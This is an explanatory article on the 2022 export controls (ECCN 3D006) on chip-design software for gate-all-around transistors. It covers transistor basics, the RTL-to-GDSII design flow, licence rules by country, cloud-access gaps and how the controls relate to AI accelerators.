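# Export controls on design software for gate-all-around chips and their effect on AI accelerators

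## What are gate-all-around transistors, chip design software and export licences?

Export controls on design software for gate-all-around chips are legal limits on exporting the programs engineers use to design chips with the newest kind of transistor. They date from December 2021, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which arms and dual-use (civil and military) items to control, added this software to its list. Each member applies the list through its own law. In the United States, *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) created a new entry for the software, 3D006, effective October 14, 2022. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls on commercial and dual-use items.

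Chip design software produces a file that a factory must turn into silicon, using machines that other rules restrict. Companies need the software because they cannot arrange billions of transistors by hand. Whether the control affects AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, therefore depends on what the software does for a designer and what the designer still has to get from others.

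### The transistor and its gate

A transistor in a processor is a switch for electric current. Current flows between two electrodes, the source and the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate is a metal electrode next to the channel, separated from it by a thin layer of insulator. A high enough voltage on the gate draws mobile charge into the channel, forming a conducting layer that connects the source to the drain and turns the switch on. Removing the voltage should turn it off.

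In a very small transistor, the gate does not completely stop the current. Ye, Ernst and Khare (2019), in *The Last Silicon Transistor*, trace the problem to the drain, whose voltage can also open a conducting path. This hardly matters in a long channel, but as each generation of chips shortened the channel, the drain's influence grew, and charge began to leak through silicon too far below the gate for it to control. A transistor that leaks this way is never completely off, so it wastes power and gives off heat even when idle, and a processor contains billions of transistors.

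Manufacturers responded by thinning the channel and putting the gate on more sides of it. In the older planar transistor, the gate covers only the top of the channel. In the FinFET, which Intel brought to market in 2011, the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. The bottom of the fin is still connected to the silicon below, and some current leaks there. In a gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET), the channel is separated from the silicon below, so the gate can surround it completely.

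Researchers reported the first silicon gate-all-around device in 1990. Early versions used very thin wires as channels. A thin wire leaks little current but also carries little, so the transistor switches slowly. The version that reached production instead uses several flat sheets stacked on top of one another. According to Ye and colleagues, IBM Research showed in 2017 that stacked nanosheets gave more channel width than a FinFET of the same chip area. IBM stacked three sheets in each device, with widths from 8 to 50 nanometres (nm).

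Circuit designers also choose the width of the channel. A wider channel carries more current and switches faster, but uses more power. Fins all have to be about the same height, so a designer who wants a stronger FinFET must add whole fins. Nanosheets can vary in width, and *Entering nanosheet transistor era*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, describes the resulting trade-off between more current and less area and capacitance.

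Gate-all-around transistors still leak some current. *Gate-Drain Leakage Enhanced by Drain-Induced Dielectric Barrier Lowering* (2026) proposes that one leakage current comes from charge tunnelling through the insulator between the gate and the drain, a path that wrapping the gate around the channel does not block.

### Node names

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, after a length, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. According to Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, until the mid-1990s this number matched both the length of a transistor's gate and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each new node cut both lengths by about 30 percent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled the number that fitted on a chip.

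After that, the dimensions diverged, but chipmakers kept naming nodes the same way. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. Intel's first FinFETs, at the 22 nm node, had 26 nm gates and fins 8 nm wide. The name "3 nm" therefore doesn't mean that any part of the chip measures 3 nm.

Chips with the same node number can also have different transistor structures. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, builds its 3 nm chips from FinFETs. It switched to nanosheets at 2 nm, and says volume production at that node began in the fourth quarter of 2025. Samsung had chosen nanosheets for its 3 nm node by 2019, as Ye and colleagues reported at the time. The Wassenaar members wrote their rule around the gate-all-around structure, whereas a rule that named "3 nm" would have treated the two kinds of transistor alike.

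### Designers, software suppliers and foundries

Many companies that sell advanced chips, including Nvidia, own no chip factory. They design the chips and pay a foundry to make them. According to its annual report for 2025, the foundry TSMC has never designed or sold a chip under its own name, and that year it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

Both sides depend on a third kind of company, which supplies electronic design automation (EDA), the software that engineers use to design, check and optimise chips. US export law calls this software electronic computer-aided design (ECAD). The three leading suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based software arm of a German group. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, claim that every advanced chip is designed with their tools. All three have recently begun to sell AI agents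 that take on parts of an engineer's work. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, points out that the agents still depend on the older tools, so a designer who loses access to the tools cannot switch to the agents instead.

### From RTL to GDSII

A small circuit is enough to show what the software does. *LibreLane*, a tutorial from the German research institute IHP, takes an eight-bit counter through the free design flow of the same name. The counter goes from 0 to 255, adding one at each clock tick, and then starts again.

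The engineer first writes about a dozen lines of text specifying that at each tick the count returns to zero if someone has pressed reset, and otherwise goes up by one. This register-transfer level (RTL) description specifies which values the circuit stores and how they change from tick to tick, without describing any transistors. In a second short file, the engineer sets the target speed, here one tick every 10 nanoseconds, or 100 million a second.

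The next step is synthesis, in which the software translates the text into a netlist, a list of logic gates and storage cells with the connections between them. Eight bits need eight flip-flops, storage cells that hold one bit each. Adding one to a binary number flips a bit exactly when all the bits below it are 1, so the logic for the top bit depends on the other seven. Many arrangements of gates can do this, some smaller and others faster, and the software searches for one that meets the clock target.

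The netlist has no physical layout yet. Floorplanning sets the outline of the circuit, the position of its pins and the supply of power. Placement then finds a spot for every gate, keeping connected gates close together where it can, because long wires slow signals down and use more energy. The clock signal has to reach all the flip-flops at nearly the same moment, so the software builds a branching tree of small amplifiers, called buffers, to carry it. In the counter, one root buffer leads to three others, and the tree ends at the eight flip-flops. A large chip has millions of flip-flops, and its clock tree takes considerable work to design. Finally, routing draws the metal wires that connect everything, in layers above the transistors.

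What follows is a round of checks. LibreLane's *Newcomers’ Tutorial*, which uses a 32-bit multiplier as its example, describes the main ones. A design-rule check compares the drawn shapes with the foundry's rules, such as the smallest gap it allows between two wires. A second check works backwards from the drawing to a circuit and confirms that it matches the netlist. Static timing analysis then adds up the delays along each path that a signal can take and compares the total with the deadline that the clock sets:

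slack = required arrival time − actual arrival time

Negative slack means that the signal arrives too late and the chip will fail at that speed. The software repeats the calculation for different "corners", which are combinations of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature. With a clock tick every 25 nanoseconds, the multiplier had at least 16.2 nanoseconds to spare in all nine corners. A signal can also arrive too early and overwrite a value that the next flip-flop has not finished reading. The smallest margin against this was 0.11 nanoseconds.

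Power needs the same attention. A standard approximation for the power that a circuit draws is

P ≈ αCV²f + V·I

where α is the share of the circuit that switches at each tick, C its capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and I the leakage current. Because the voltage enters the first term squared, lowering it by 10 percent cuts that term by 19 percent. It also slows the gates down and uses up slack. A designer who improves one figure tends to damage the other, and so the work goes round in a loop. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025), a comparison of free and commercial tools on circuits for high-energy physics, treats the number of trips round this loop as a measure of quality in itself: it counts every full rerun of placement and routing that engineers need before the timing works, alongside area, power and slack. The counter gets through in one pass.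 For a real product the whole process can take months, and much of what a customer pays an EDA supplier for is software that gets to a good answer in fewer rounds.

Once the layout passes, the software saves it as a GDSII file, which describes the geometry of each layer. The foundry uses the file to make the photomasks that print the pattern onto silicon. BIS describes a complete RTL-to-GDSII product as one that covers this whole route, and 3D006 refers to it by name.

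The counter's RTL is not specific to any factory. The factory-specific information comes from the process design kit (PDK), a set of files in which a foundry describes one of its processes: models of its transistors, its layout rules and the data the tools need for their checks. The PDK comes with libraries of standard cells, which LibreLane's *Process Design Kits* describes as small patterns for basic functions, such as a logical AND, whose timing has already been analysed. In IHP's tutorial, one option in the command selects the PDK. Changing that option produces a different layout from the same dozen lines of text, with different cells and different delays.

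Foundries and design software vendors cooperate closely on leading-edge chips. TSMC certifies electronic design automation (EDA) tools for its advanced processes, and by 2025 it had given customers around 4,000 process design kits (PDKs) and more than 58,000 technology files. The designer of a nanosheet chip needs both a tool that supports nanosheets and a PDK from a foundry that makes them. If either is lost, the work stops. The US control applies to the tool, whether or not it is exported with a PDK.

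### AI accelerators

TSMC divides AI accelerators into GPUs, which began as graphics processors, and application-specific chips (ASICs), which a company designs for its own narrower purpose. Both mostly multiply and add numbers. Because many of these operations can run at the same time, an accelerator gets faster when it has more arithmetic units, and transistor density determines how many units fit.

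Power limits how many of a chip's transistors can run at once. Ye and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a chip can reasonably shed about 100 watts of heat per square centimetre, and that this figure had not changed for a decade. Under a fixed limit, a design that uses 30 percent less energy per operation can perform about 1.4 times as many operations in the same time (1 ÷ 0.7). Transistors that leak less and switch at a lower voltage are attractive because they reduce the energy used per operation.

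The performance gain from gate-all-around transistors is harder to estimate. BIS justified the control partly by saying that the new structure allows chips to run 50 percent faster than "bulk technologies". That term usually refers to older planar transistors, and accelerator designers had moved to FinFETs years before, so their gain is probably much smaller. TSMC began nanosheet production only at the end of 2025, so the accelerators it made in volume during the first three years of the US control used FinFETs. However, designers need the software as soon as they start work on a new node, well before production.

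### How an export licence works

An exporter first finds the item on BIS's Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3D006, the "3" stands for electronics and the "D" for software. The entry gives the reasons for the control, in this case national security and anti-terrorism. The exporter then looks up the destination in the Commerce Country Chart, a table of countries against reasons, where an "X" means that the export needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. One exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers shipments to a set of friendly countries on certain conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. The effect of a licence requirement on a given country therefore depends on how BIS decides the applications. The rules still apply after the item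 leaves the United States, whether it goes to a third country or to a new user in the same one, and for software a download counts as an export. Separate restrictions apply to particular customers. An organisation on the US Entity List may need a licence even for software that anyone else in its country can buy without one.

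## What does the 2022 control cover, and which countries apply it?

The control began with changes that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to at their December 2021 plenary meeting. Under electronics, the *Summary of Changes* (2021), dated December 22, 2021, lists a new entry for EDA software, 3.D.6, with three technical notes, and a new definition of the gate-all-around transistor. Wassenaar works by consensus, so all 42 members, including Russia, accepted the entry.

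The United States announced its version on August 12, 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine* (2022), and published the legal text three days later. The same rule also covered gallium oxide and diamond as base materials for chips, and pressure gain combustion, a way of getting more work out of the fuel in a gas turbine. Those controls took effect on publication. The control on EDA software took effect 60 days later, on October 14, because the bureau's technical advisory committees wanted the industry to have a chance to comment. Comments closed on September 14.

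Orders already in transit on October 14 could still be exported without a licence if they left before November 14. The Bureau of Industry and Security worded this transitional clause for goods "on dock for loading" or "en route aboard a carrier", which fits poorly with software that customers can download.

The US also introduced a much broader set of restrictions on chips and chipmaking for China in October 2022. 3D006 is separate from those restrictions, with its own text and licence policy.

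### The wording of the entry

3D006 combines three conditions, the last of which a product can meet in two ways:

EDA software
AND specially designed for the development of chips with any gate-all-around structure
AND (specially designed for implementing RTL to GDSII OR specially designed for optimising power or timing rules)

The legal definition of EDA software covers tools for printed circuit boards as well as chips. Nearly everything an EDA supplier sells meets this definition, so the control's scope depends mainly on its other conditions.

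"Specially designed" is a legal test with its own list of exclusions, and BIS acknowledged in 2022 that it can be difficult to apply to EDA tools because suppliers keep the details of their products secret. US export law defines "development" as every stage before serial production, from the first concept through the layout to the prototype, so 3D006 does not cover software that runs factory machines once the chip is in production.

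The entry applies to "any" gate-all-around structure, regardless of how many such transistors the chip has, its node, its speed or its purpose. The same control therefore covers tools for nanosheet phone processors and tools for nanosheet AI accelerators, and the text does not mention AI.

BIS defines a gate-all-around transistor as a device with one or more semiconductor channels and a common gate that surrounds all of them and controls their current. A note to the definition lists nanosheet, nanowire and surrounding-gate transistors as examples. The definition excludes FinFETs because the bottom of the fin has no gate. It does not specify silicon, so a transistor with a germanium channel would also count. It is less clear whether the definition covers forksheet transistors, a candidate for later nodes. In a forksheet transistor, a wall of insulator replaces the gate on one side of each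 sheet, so a supplier could argue that the gate does not surround the channel.

#### RTL to GDSII

Paragraph a of the entry covers software specially designed for "implementing" RTL to GDSII "or equivalent standard". For the eight-bit counter described earlier, this includes every step from the dozen lines of text to the file sent to the foundry. The technical notes limit RTL to synchronous digital circuits, whose parts change state in step with a clock.

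The words "or equivalent standard" prevent a supplier from avoiding the control by having its tool save the layout in another format. BIS gives the Open Artwork System Interchange Standard (OASIS) as an example of an equivalent in a newer entry, 3D907, which covers software that reconstructs a chip's layout from microscope images.

It is unclear how much of the route from RTL to GDSII a product must cover. BIS's explanation of the rule describes a "complete" product, but the entry itself does not use that word, and BIS acknowledged that suppliers often sell their software in modules. It is therefore open to argument whether a routing program sold on its own "implements" RTL to GDSII.

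#### Power and timing

Paragraph b covers many of those modules anyway. It applies to software specially designed for "optimization of power or timing rules", a phrase that none of the technical notes explains. The clearest example is probably a program that swaps in larger gates on a path that is too slow, or less leaky gates on a path with time to spare. A standalone program that only checks whether two wires are too close together optimises neither power nor timing, so it probably isn't covered.

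Paragraph b also matters for analogue circuits, such as the amplifiers in a radio. Analogue designers do not start from an RTL description, which is used for digital circuits, so a tool for purely analogue work is very unlikely to fall under paragraph a.

The control's wording has barely changed since 2022. As of August 2026, the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, had the same clauses, reasons for control and licence terms. BIS had added an introductory phrase to the technical notes, which doesn't change their substance.

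### What stays outside

3D006 covers only design software. Finished chips, such as nanosheet processors, and the machines that manufacture them, such as etching machines, have their own entries on the Commerce Control List.

Most EDA software also falls outside 3D006. A complete RTL-to-GDSII product made for FinFET chips meets the last condition in the entry but has no special link to gate-all-around transistors. It usually falls under 3D991, which is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so the list itself requires no licence for China. A supplier could also design a program specially to simulate the physics of a single nanosheet transistor, but it would not be 3D006 software unless it also took a circuit from RTL to GDSII or optimised power or timing.

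A note in the regulations excludes process design kits (PDKs), the files a foundry supplies to chip designers, from two entries on chipmaking technology unless they include libraries for certain controlled chips. For a nanosheet chip, the design software may therefore need a licence when the PDK does not, unless another rule restricts the PDK.

### Which sales need a licence

BIS placed 3D006 in column 2 of the country chart for national security and column 1 for anti-terrorism. The anti-terrorism column adds little because it covers a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, that already face much wider restrictions.

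The national security column largely determines which destinations require a licence. Under *Part 742* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, column 2 means that an exporter needs a licence for every destination outside Country Group A:1. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* defines A:1 as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. Synopsys can therefore send a gate-all-around design tool to a customer in Japan, South Korea, Germany or the United Kingdom without applying for a licence, unless the particular customer or use triggers another rule. The exemption depends on membership of the group, not on whether the country has written 3D006 into its own law.

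For other countries, two licence exceptions matter.

Technology and Software under Restriction (TSR) lets exporters send some software that BIS controls for national security to the many countries in Group B, once the customer has promised in writing not to pass it on to certain destinations. BIS made TSR unavailable for 3D006. This affected sales to Group B countries such as Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, where a written promise would otherwise have been enough. It changed nothing for China, which is not in Group B.

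The licence exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) is available, and BIS named it in the 2022 rule as one way to export the software without a licence. The entry lists TSR but not STA because it lists only exceptions whose availability BIS sets entry by entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) proposed to state explicitly that STA is not one of these, as part of an effort to get exporters to use it more.

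BIS narrows STA for an item by adding a special condition to its entry. The preceding entry, 3D005, has a condition that bars exporters from using STA for Country Group A:6, a second tier of friendly destinations that includes Taiwan, Israel and Singapore. 3D006 has no such condition, so a supplier can send a gate-all-around tool to a chip designer in Taiwan, or to TSMC, by completing the required paperwork, without waiting for BIS to decide. In the United Arab Emirates, only organisations that BIS has approved can receive anything under STA.

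The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.20 License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* requires the recipient to sign a statement before the shipment. The recipient confirms that the supplier has disclosed the item's classification, accepts that one of the usual exceptions for re-exports no longer applies, and agrees to collect the same kind of statement from the next recipient if it passes the item on under STA.

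| Destination | Licence for 3D006 software? | BIS's policy on applications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | No | Not applicable |
| Taiwan, Israel, Singapore | Yes, unless the exporter uses STA | Approval, unless there is a significant risk of diversion to a country of national security concern |
| Malaysia, Saudi Arabia | Yes | The same |
| China | Yes | Approval for civil users and uses; presumption of denial if the software would materially help weapons systems |
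| Russia | Yes | Denial, with few exceptions |

Software written outside the United States can also need a US licence. Lawyers from Covington explained the general rule at a June 2026 briefing for suppliers held by the ESD Alliance (2026), the EDA industry's trade association. US law applies to a foreign-made product if more than 25 percent of it is controlled American content, or more than 10 percent if it is going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. It also covers some foreign products with less American content because their makers used American technology or software to create them. A European supplier that built a nanosheet tool around licensed American code would have to calculate the share of controlled American content before selling the tool to China.

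### How BIS reviews applications for China

As written, 3D006 does not ban sales to China. *Part 742* sets a general policy of approving applications when the buyer is a civil organisation that will use the item for civil purposes. It sets a presumption of denial when the export would make a "material contribution" to developing, producing, maintaining, repairing or operating weapons systems. BIS reviews every application for the risk that the item will reach a military user.

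The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) introduced the material-contribution test in October 2020, before the 2022 control, for national security items going to China, Russia and Venezuela. Exports to Russia have since come under a much stricter policy, and this part of the rules now covers Burma, Cambodia and Nicaragua as well as China and Venezuela.

Officials weigh several factors, including whether the item suits its stated purpose and how much it could add to the importing country's weapons. They also consider whether any of the parties does military work, whether BIS has refused any of them before, and whether US officials can carry out on-site checks. Another factor is whether the importing country's government has policies that support turning civil imports to military use. This gives officials considerable discretion in China's case, since Beijing openly promotes "military-civil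 fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. A Chinese internet company that wants to design a nanosheet accelerator for its own data centres has a civil purpose and should get its licence under the general policy, but an official who doubts that the chips will stay in those data centres has grounds to refuse.

The policy for China is still milder for 3D006 than for some neighbouring entries. For software under 3D907, the entry on reconstructing layouts, BIS applies a presumption of denial for China whatever the use. If several policies apply to one sale, BIS follows the most restrictive, so a buyer subject to a stricter rule on chipmaking or on named companies does not benefit from the milder terms of 3D006.

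BIS also assesses how a proposed export would affect the US defence industrial base, and may refuse a licence if the harm would be significant.

Congress made individual licence applications confidential by default in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Outsiders can read the licensing policy, but they usually learn of a decision only when a company discloses it. Under a general policy of approval, officials could grant many licences or very few, depending on how readily they accept that a buyer is civilian.

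### Downloads and licence keys

Downloads count as exports because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". This applies even if the person downloading works for an American company's Shanghai office.

The control also covers software keys. EDA suppliers commonly lock their tools with keys that expire, so a customer that has already installed a program needs a new key to keep using it. The lawyers at the ESD Alliance briefing pointed out that a US rule of December 2024 confirmed that these keys are subject to the same controls as the software they unlock. A customer in China that had installed a controlled tool before October 2022 could not count on renewing its key without a licence.

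### Foreign engineers in the United States

US law also treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If a company shows controlled source code to a foreign national in California, BIS regards this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Showing the code on a screen can be enough. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. For everyone else, BIS goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it would treat an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

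The definition of a deemed export includes source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. Customers normally get their EDA tools in compiled form, so a Chinese national who works for a chip company in California can use a gate-all-around tool without any deemed export of the software. If Synopsys employs a Chinese national in California to write that tool, there is a deemed export, because the job requires reading the source code. The rule therefore affects companies that make EDA software much more than companies that design chips with it.

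### Online services

Suppliers can also let customers use a tool without giving them a copy. The customer logs in to the supplier's server, where the program runs, and receives only the display and the results. BIS has long held that providing this access is not in itself an export.

The position dates from January 13, 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered a company's questions about grid and cloud computing. In a passage quoted by the software trade association BSA (2023), BIS reasoned that renting out computing capacity falls outside the regulations because the provider does not ship or transmit any product, software or technology to the user. In 2014 another company asked BIS about an online store whose customers used full-featured applications in the cloud without downloading them. BIS replied that the software is not exported as long as users do not download it,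 according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

Neither opinion was about chip design, but by the same reasoning an engineer in Shenzhen could use a gate-all-around tool on a server in Oregon without any export of 3D006 software. EDA suppliers were likewise advised in June 2026 that providing software as a service "does not inherently involve an export".

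"Inherently" leaves room for several exceptions. If the customer has to download part of the program, that part may need a licence. If the supplier puts the tool on a server in Singapore, it has exported the tool to Singapore. The Covington lawyers also warned that technology a customer creates with an online service may be controlled even when access to the service is not, which matters when the engineer in Shenzhen wants to take a finished layout home. Separate rules cover who the customer is and what the chip is for.

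The gap matters more for EDA than for most controlled goods, because a designer can do almost everything remotely that a local copy would allow. Remote use also lets the supplier keep control of the software, since it can see who logs in and can close the account. Members of Congress have tried to extend export-control law to remote access, and the ESD Alliance briefing listed it among the subjects of bipartisan export-control bills in 2026.

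### Adoption by other governments

Outside the United States too, the Wassenaar entry binds companies only once it is part of their own country's law. The European Union added it to its law about 13 months after the plenary. WorldECR's *EU publishes list of amendments to Annex 1 of export control regulation* (2022) had reported on the planned changes by November 2022. According to the European Commission's *2022 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2023), the Commission published them on January 11, 2023, as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/66, which replaced the list in Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation, 2021/821. The new entries include EDA software for gate-all-around chips, and the update also adds the definition of the transistor. An EU regulation binds every member state directly, so the entry also applies in Cyprus, which does not belong to Wassenaar. National authorities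 still decide on the licences. The EU list does not include the American policy on China, so a Dutch or German official applies European criteria to an application for a sale to Shanghai.

Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined the same consensus in December 2021, and each puts the list into law separately. Japan uses orders under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and South Korea uses a ministerial notice under its Foreign Trade Act. The United Kingdom uses its own version of the pre-Brexit EU dual-use regulation, which it has amended separately since leaving. Exporters in these countries face their own governments' licence requirements as well as any American requirements that still apply to the software abroad.

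The American control matters most for the products that most advanced designers use, because Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA are all based in the United States. Adoption by other countries prevents smaller suppliers in Europe or Asia from selling China tools that these three companies cannot.

Taiwan is not a member of Wassenaar, although its largest foundry makes most of the world's advanced chips. It had no vote on the entry and gets no automatic exemption from the American licence requirement, which is why STA matters so much there. Taiwan has long modelled its list of controlled goods on the EU's, so the entry can still become part of Taiwanese law.

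Russia is in the reverse position, a Wassenaar member that the United States treats as a target. American exporters need a licence to send Russia any item on the Commerce Control List, and BIS refuses nearly all applications. Yet Russia still takes part in Wassenaar's decisions, and any change to the shared text needs its consent. When BIS published 3D006, it asked the industry for ideas that might go into future proposals to revise that text. The United States can amend its own text alone, and in September 2024 it and its partners introduced their next controls on gate-all-around technology outside Wassenaar.

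## Why did governments target this software?

Wassenaar members negotiate in private, so the main public statement of reasons comes from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its August 2022 rule that gate-all-around structures are "key to scaling to 3 nanometer and below technology nodes", because a gate on all sides can still control a very small channel. It expected the resulting chips to be faster, smaller, more efficient and more resistant to radiation, and named defence satellites among their military uses.

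Energetic particles in orbit free electric charge as they pass through a chip's silicon, which can flip a stored bit or damage the circuit. BIS did not explain why a gate-all-around chip would withstand this radiation better, but a likely reason is that its thin sheets contain little silicon for a particle to disturb. Satellites have usually carried chips several generations older than those in phones, so this argument mostly concerned future military electronics.

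The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave only brief reasons for controlling the design software as well as the chips. Defence and aerospace companies already designed complex chips with EDA tools, and engineers had used such tools for the first gate-all-around test chip to put a whole system on one piece of silicon. In the BIS press release, Alan Estevez, then its head, said that advances in chips and engines "can be game changers in both the commercial and military context".

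### The Section 1758 test

BIS acted under Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In that section, which FindLaw publishes in full, Congress ordered a permanent process across several government departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that need controls. A technology qualifies if it is essential to US national security and certain older controls, such as the munitions list, do not already cover it. Officials must take three things into account:

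- how far other countries have developed the technology
- what a control would do to its development in the United States
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad

BIS stated in 2022 that the software was essential to national security and that the process had identified it. It did not say how officials had weighed the three factors, so the rule does not show how much they expected the controls to harm American suppliers or how long they thought China would need to catch up.

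Once officials identify a technology under Section 1758, they must normally require a licence to export it to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The United States has had an arms embargo on China since 1989. Congress made an exception for finished products that a company generally offers to its customers. That could include commercial EDA tools, so BIS could probably still choose whether to require a licence for China.

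Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational" in the section. In May 2022 BIS stopped classifying technologies as one or the other because it found the two categories too hard to tell apart. Software for gate-all-around chips, for example, is hard to classify because the transistor was only just reaching production, but companies had sold chip design software for decades.

### The link to AI

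BIS did not mention AI in the rule's explanation or the press release. But four days after the announcement, *US tightens export controls on chip technology* (Ma, 2022), a China Daily article, linked the software to next-generation AI chips and cited experts who accused Washington of misusing political power to keep its lead.

American officials openly tied chip controls to AI that autumn. In early September, it emerged that the government had restricted sales of Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips to China. The Biden administration announced the full policy on October 7, and 3D006 took effect a week later. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the October 7 policy as an AI policy as well as a chip policy.

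Analysts then began to describe the two measures as one campaign. ChinaTalk's *Holes In the Chip Design Software Export Controls* says the October round arguably began in August with the control on EDA software. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says the Biden administration saw export controls as an underused way to slow China's development of advanced AI.

The aim of slowing Chinese AI would fit 3D006, since designers of AI accelerators need the same tools as other chip designers. But the evidence for that aim is mostly timing, and the Wassenaar members had agreed on the entry ten months before the October policy. Russia is also unlikely to have approved a measure presented that way.

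### Few suppliers and constant updates

The strategic argument for the control depends more on the structure of the EDA industry than on satellites. In *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma*, Kleinhans describes a good chokepoint as a product that an industry cannot do without, that very few companies supply, and that new companies would struggle to start making.

Estimates of concentration in the EDA market vary. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce gave worldwide figures in *New US EDA Software Ban May Affect China's Advanced IC Design* (2022) and *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025). For China, TechNode's *The US barrs China from accessing advanced chipmaking EDA software* (2022) cites the consultancy CCID, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) gives two different figures.

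| Market and year | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2021 | Synopsys 32%, Cadence 30%, Siemens EDA 13%: together 75% | TrendForce |
| World, 2024 | Synopsys 32%, Cadence 29%, Siemens EDA 13%: together 74% | TrendForce |
| World, 2026 estimate | The same three: over 85% | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| China, about 2019 | The same three: around 90% | Reinsch and Junusova |
| China, 2020 | All foreign suppliers: 77% | TechNode |
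| China, 2024 | Chinese suppliers: just over 10% | TrendForce |
| China, 2025 estimate | The same three: nearly 70%, or over 80% | Reinsch and Junusova |

The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. The figure of over 85 percent includes Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software that Synopsys bought in 2025. Some totals also include licensed circuit blocks, known as semiconductor IP, which are not design tools. In ESD Alliance's *EDMD Q1 2026 Newsletter* (2026), these blocks account for 41 percent of the industry's $5.75 billion in quarterly revenue. The Chinese estimates are too inconsistent to show a precise trend, but in all of them foreign suppliers hold most of the market.

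The market is even more concentrated for individual steps in the design flow. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that one Synopsys program has 84 to 85 percent of the market for synthesis and another has more than 90 percent of the market for final timing checks. Foundries name the programs that customers must use for the final checks, so customers cannot use a cheaper rival for them until a foundry approves it.

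New suppliers also have to reproduce decades of accumulated code. Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, was the largest EDA company in the late 1980s when it tried to rewrite all its software. The new version came out years late, in 1992, and was slow and full of bugs. By then Cadence had overtaken Mentor.

Export controls on this software are easier to enforce because suppliers now sell it mostly by subscription. Customers used to buy permanent licences and could keep using an old version after they stopped paying for maintenance. Between about 2005 and 2015, the suppliers moved most customers to subscriptions, so a customer who stops paying loses access. TrendForce wrote in 2022 that Chinese companies could buy licences in bulk before the control began, but the software would still have to connect to its developer for licence updates.

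A pirated copy avoids that check. In 2022 a group of semiconductor companies, formed after Wassenaar added the software to its list, told BIS that pirated software keeps all its essential capabilities. A pirated tool from 2022 would still work for the processes it already supported, but it would become less useful with each new one. Foundries develop each PDK with EDA suppliers, starting about 24 months before production, and a 3 nm process has more than 25,000 design rules.

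### Acting before China needed the tools

When BIS announced the control, Chinese chip designers had little use for gate-all-around tools. TrendForce expected them to need the tools in three to five years, for 3 nm designs. It also reported that Empyrean, China's leading EDA company, had not started research on gate-all-around design.

When a government restricts software before foreign customers adopt it, its suppliers lose few existing sales, and the customers have no installed copies, trained engineers or half-finished designs to fall back on. If BIS had waited until Chinese companies were designing nanosheet chips in volume, the suppliers would have lost established revenue, and the companies would already have known how to use the tools.

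In another 2022 analysis, TrendForce predicted that the effect on China would appear in 2025 if the United States enforced the control and did not expand it. The United States introduced much broader restrictions within two months, so the forecast could not be properly tested.

Supporters could also cite Huawei as a precedent. After the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019, Synopsys and Cadence could no longer supply its chip design arm, HiSilicon. TrendForce judged that the ban had hurt Huawei without directly reducing the EDA industry's revenue. But Huawei also lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020, so its later difficulties don't show how much harm the loss of software did by itself.

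### Objections and replies

EDA software is mostly a civilian product. *Semiconductor Companies Seek Clarity on New BIS ECAD Software Control* (Export Compliance Daily, 2022) summarises comments in which an industry group estimated that the three leading suppliers had 5,000 to 10,000 customers worldwide, many of which might one day need a licence. The group asked BIS to allow licence exception TSR, which Synopsys argued was enough to protect national security.

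BIS refused that exception but kept the control narrow. Exports to most allied countries need no licence, and the written policy for China favours civilian buyers. These limits address much of the complaint about cost but less of the complaint about accuracy, because civilian and military designers would use the same tool in the same way, so BIS has to judge the customer's intentions.

The control could have an effect even though China had no factory able to make gate-all-around chips in 2022. Samsung had already adopted the new transistor, so a Chinese company with the right software could in principle have designed a chip for production in South Korea. A Chinese foundry would also need the software well before it could produce anything, because it has to design test chips and prepare a PDK while it develops the process.

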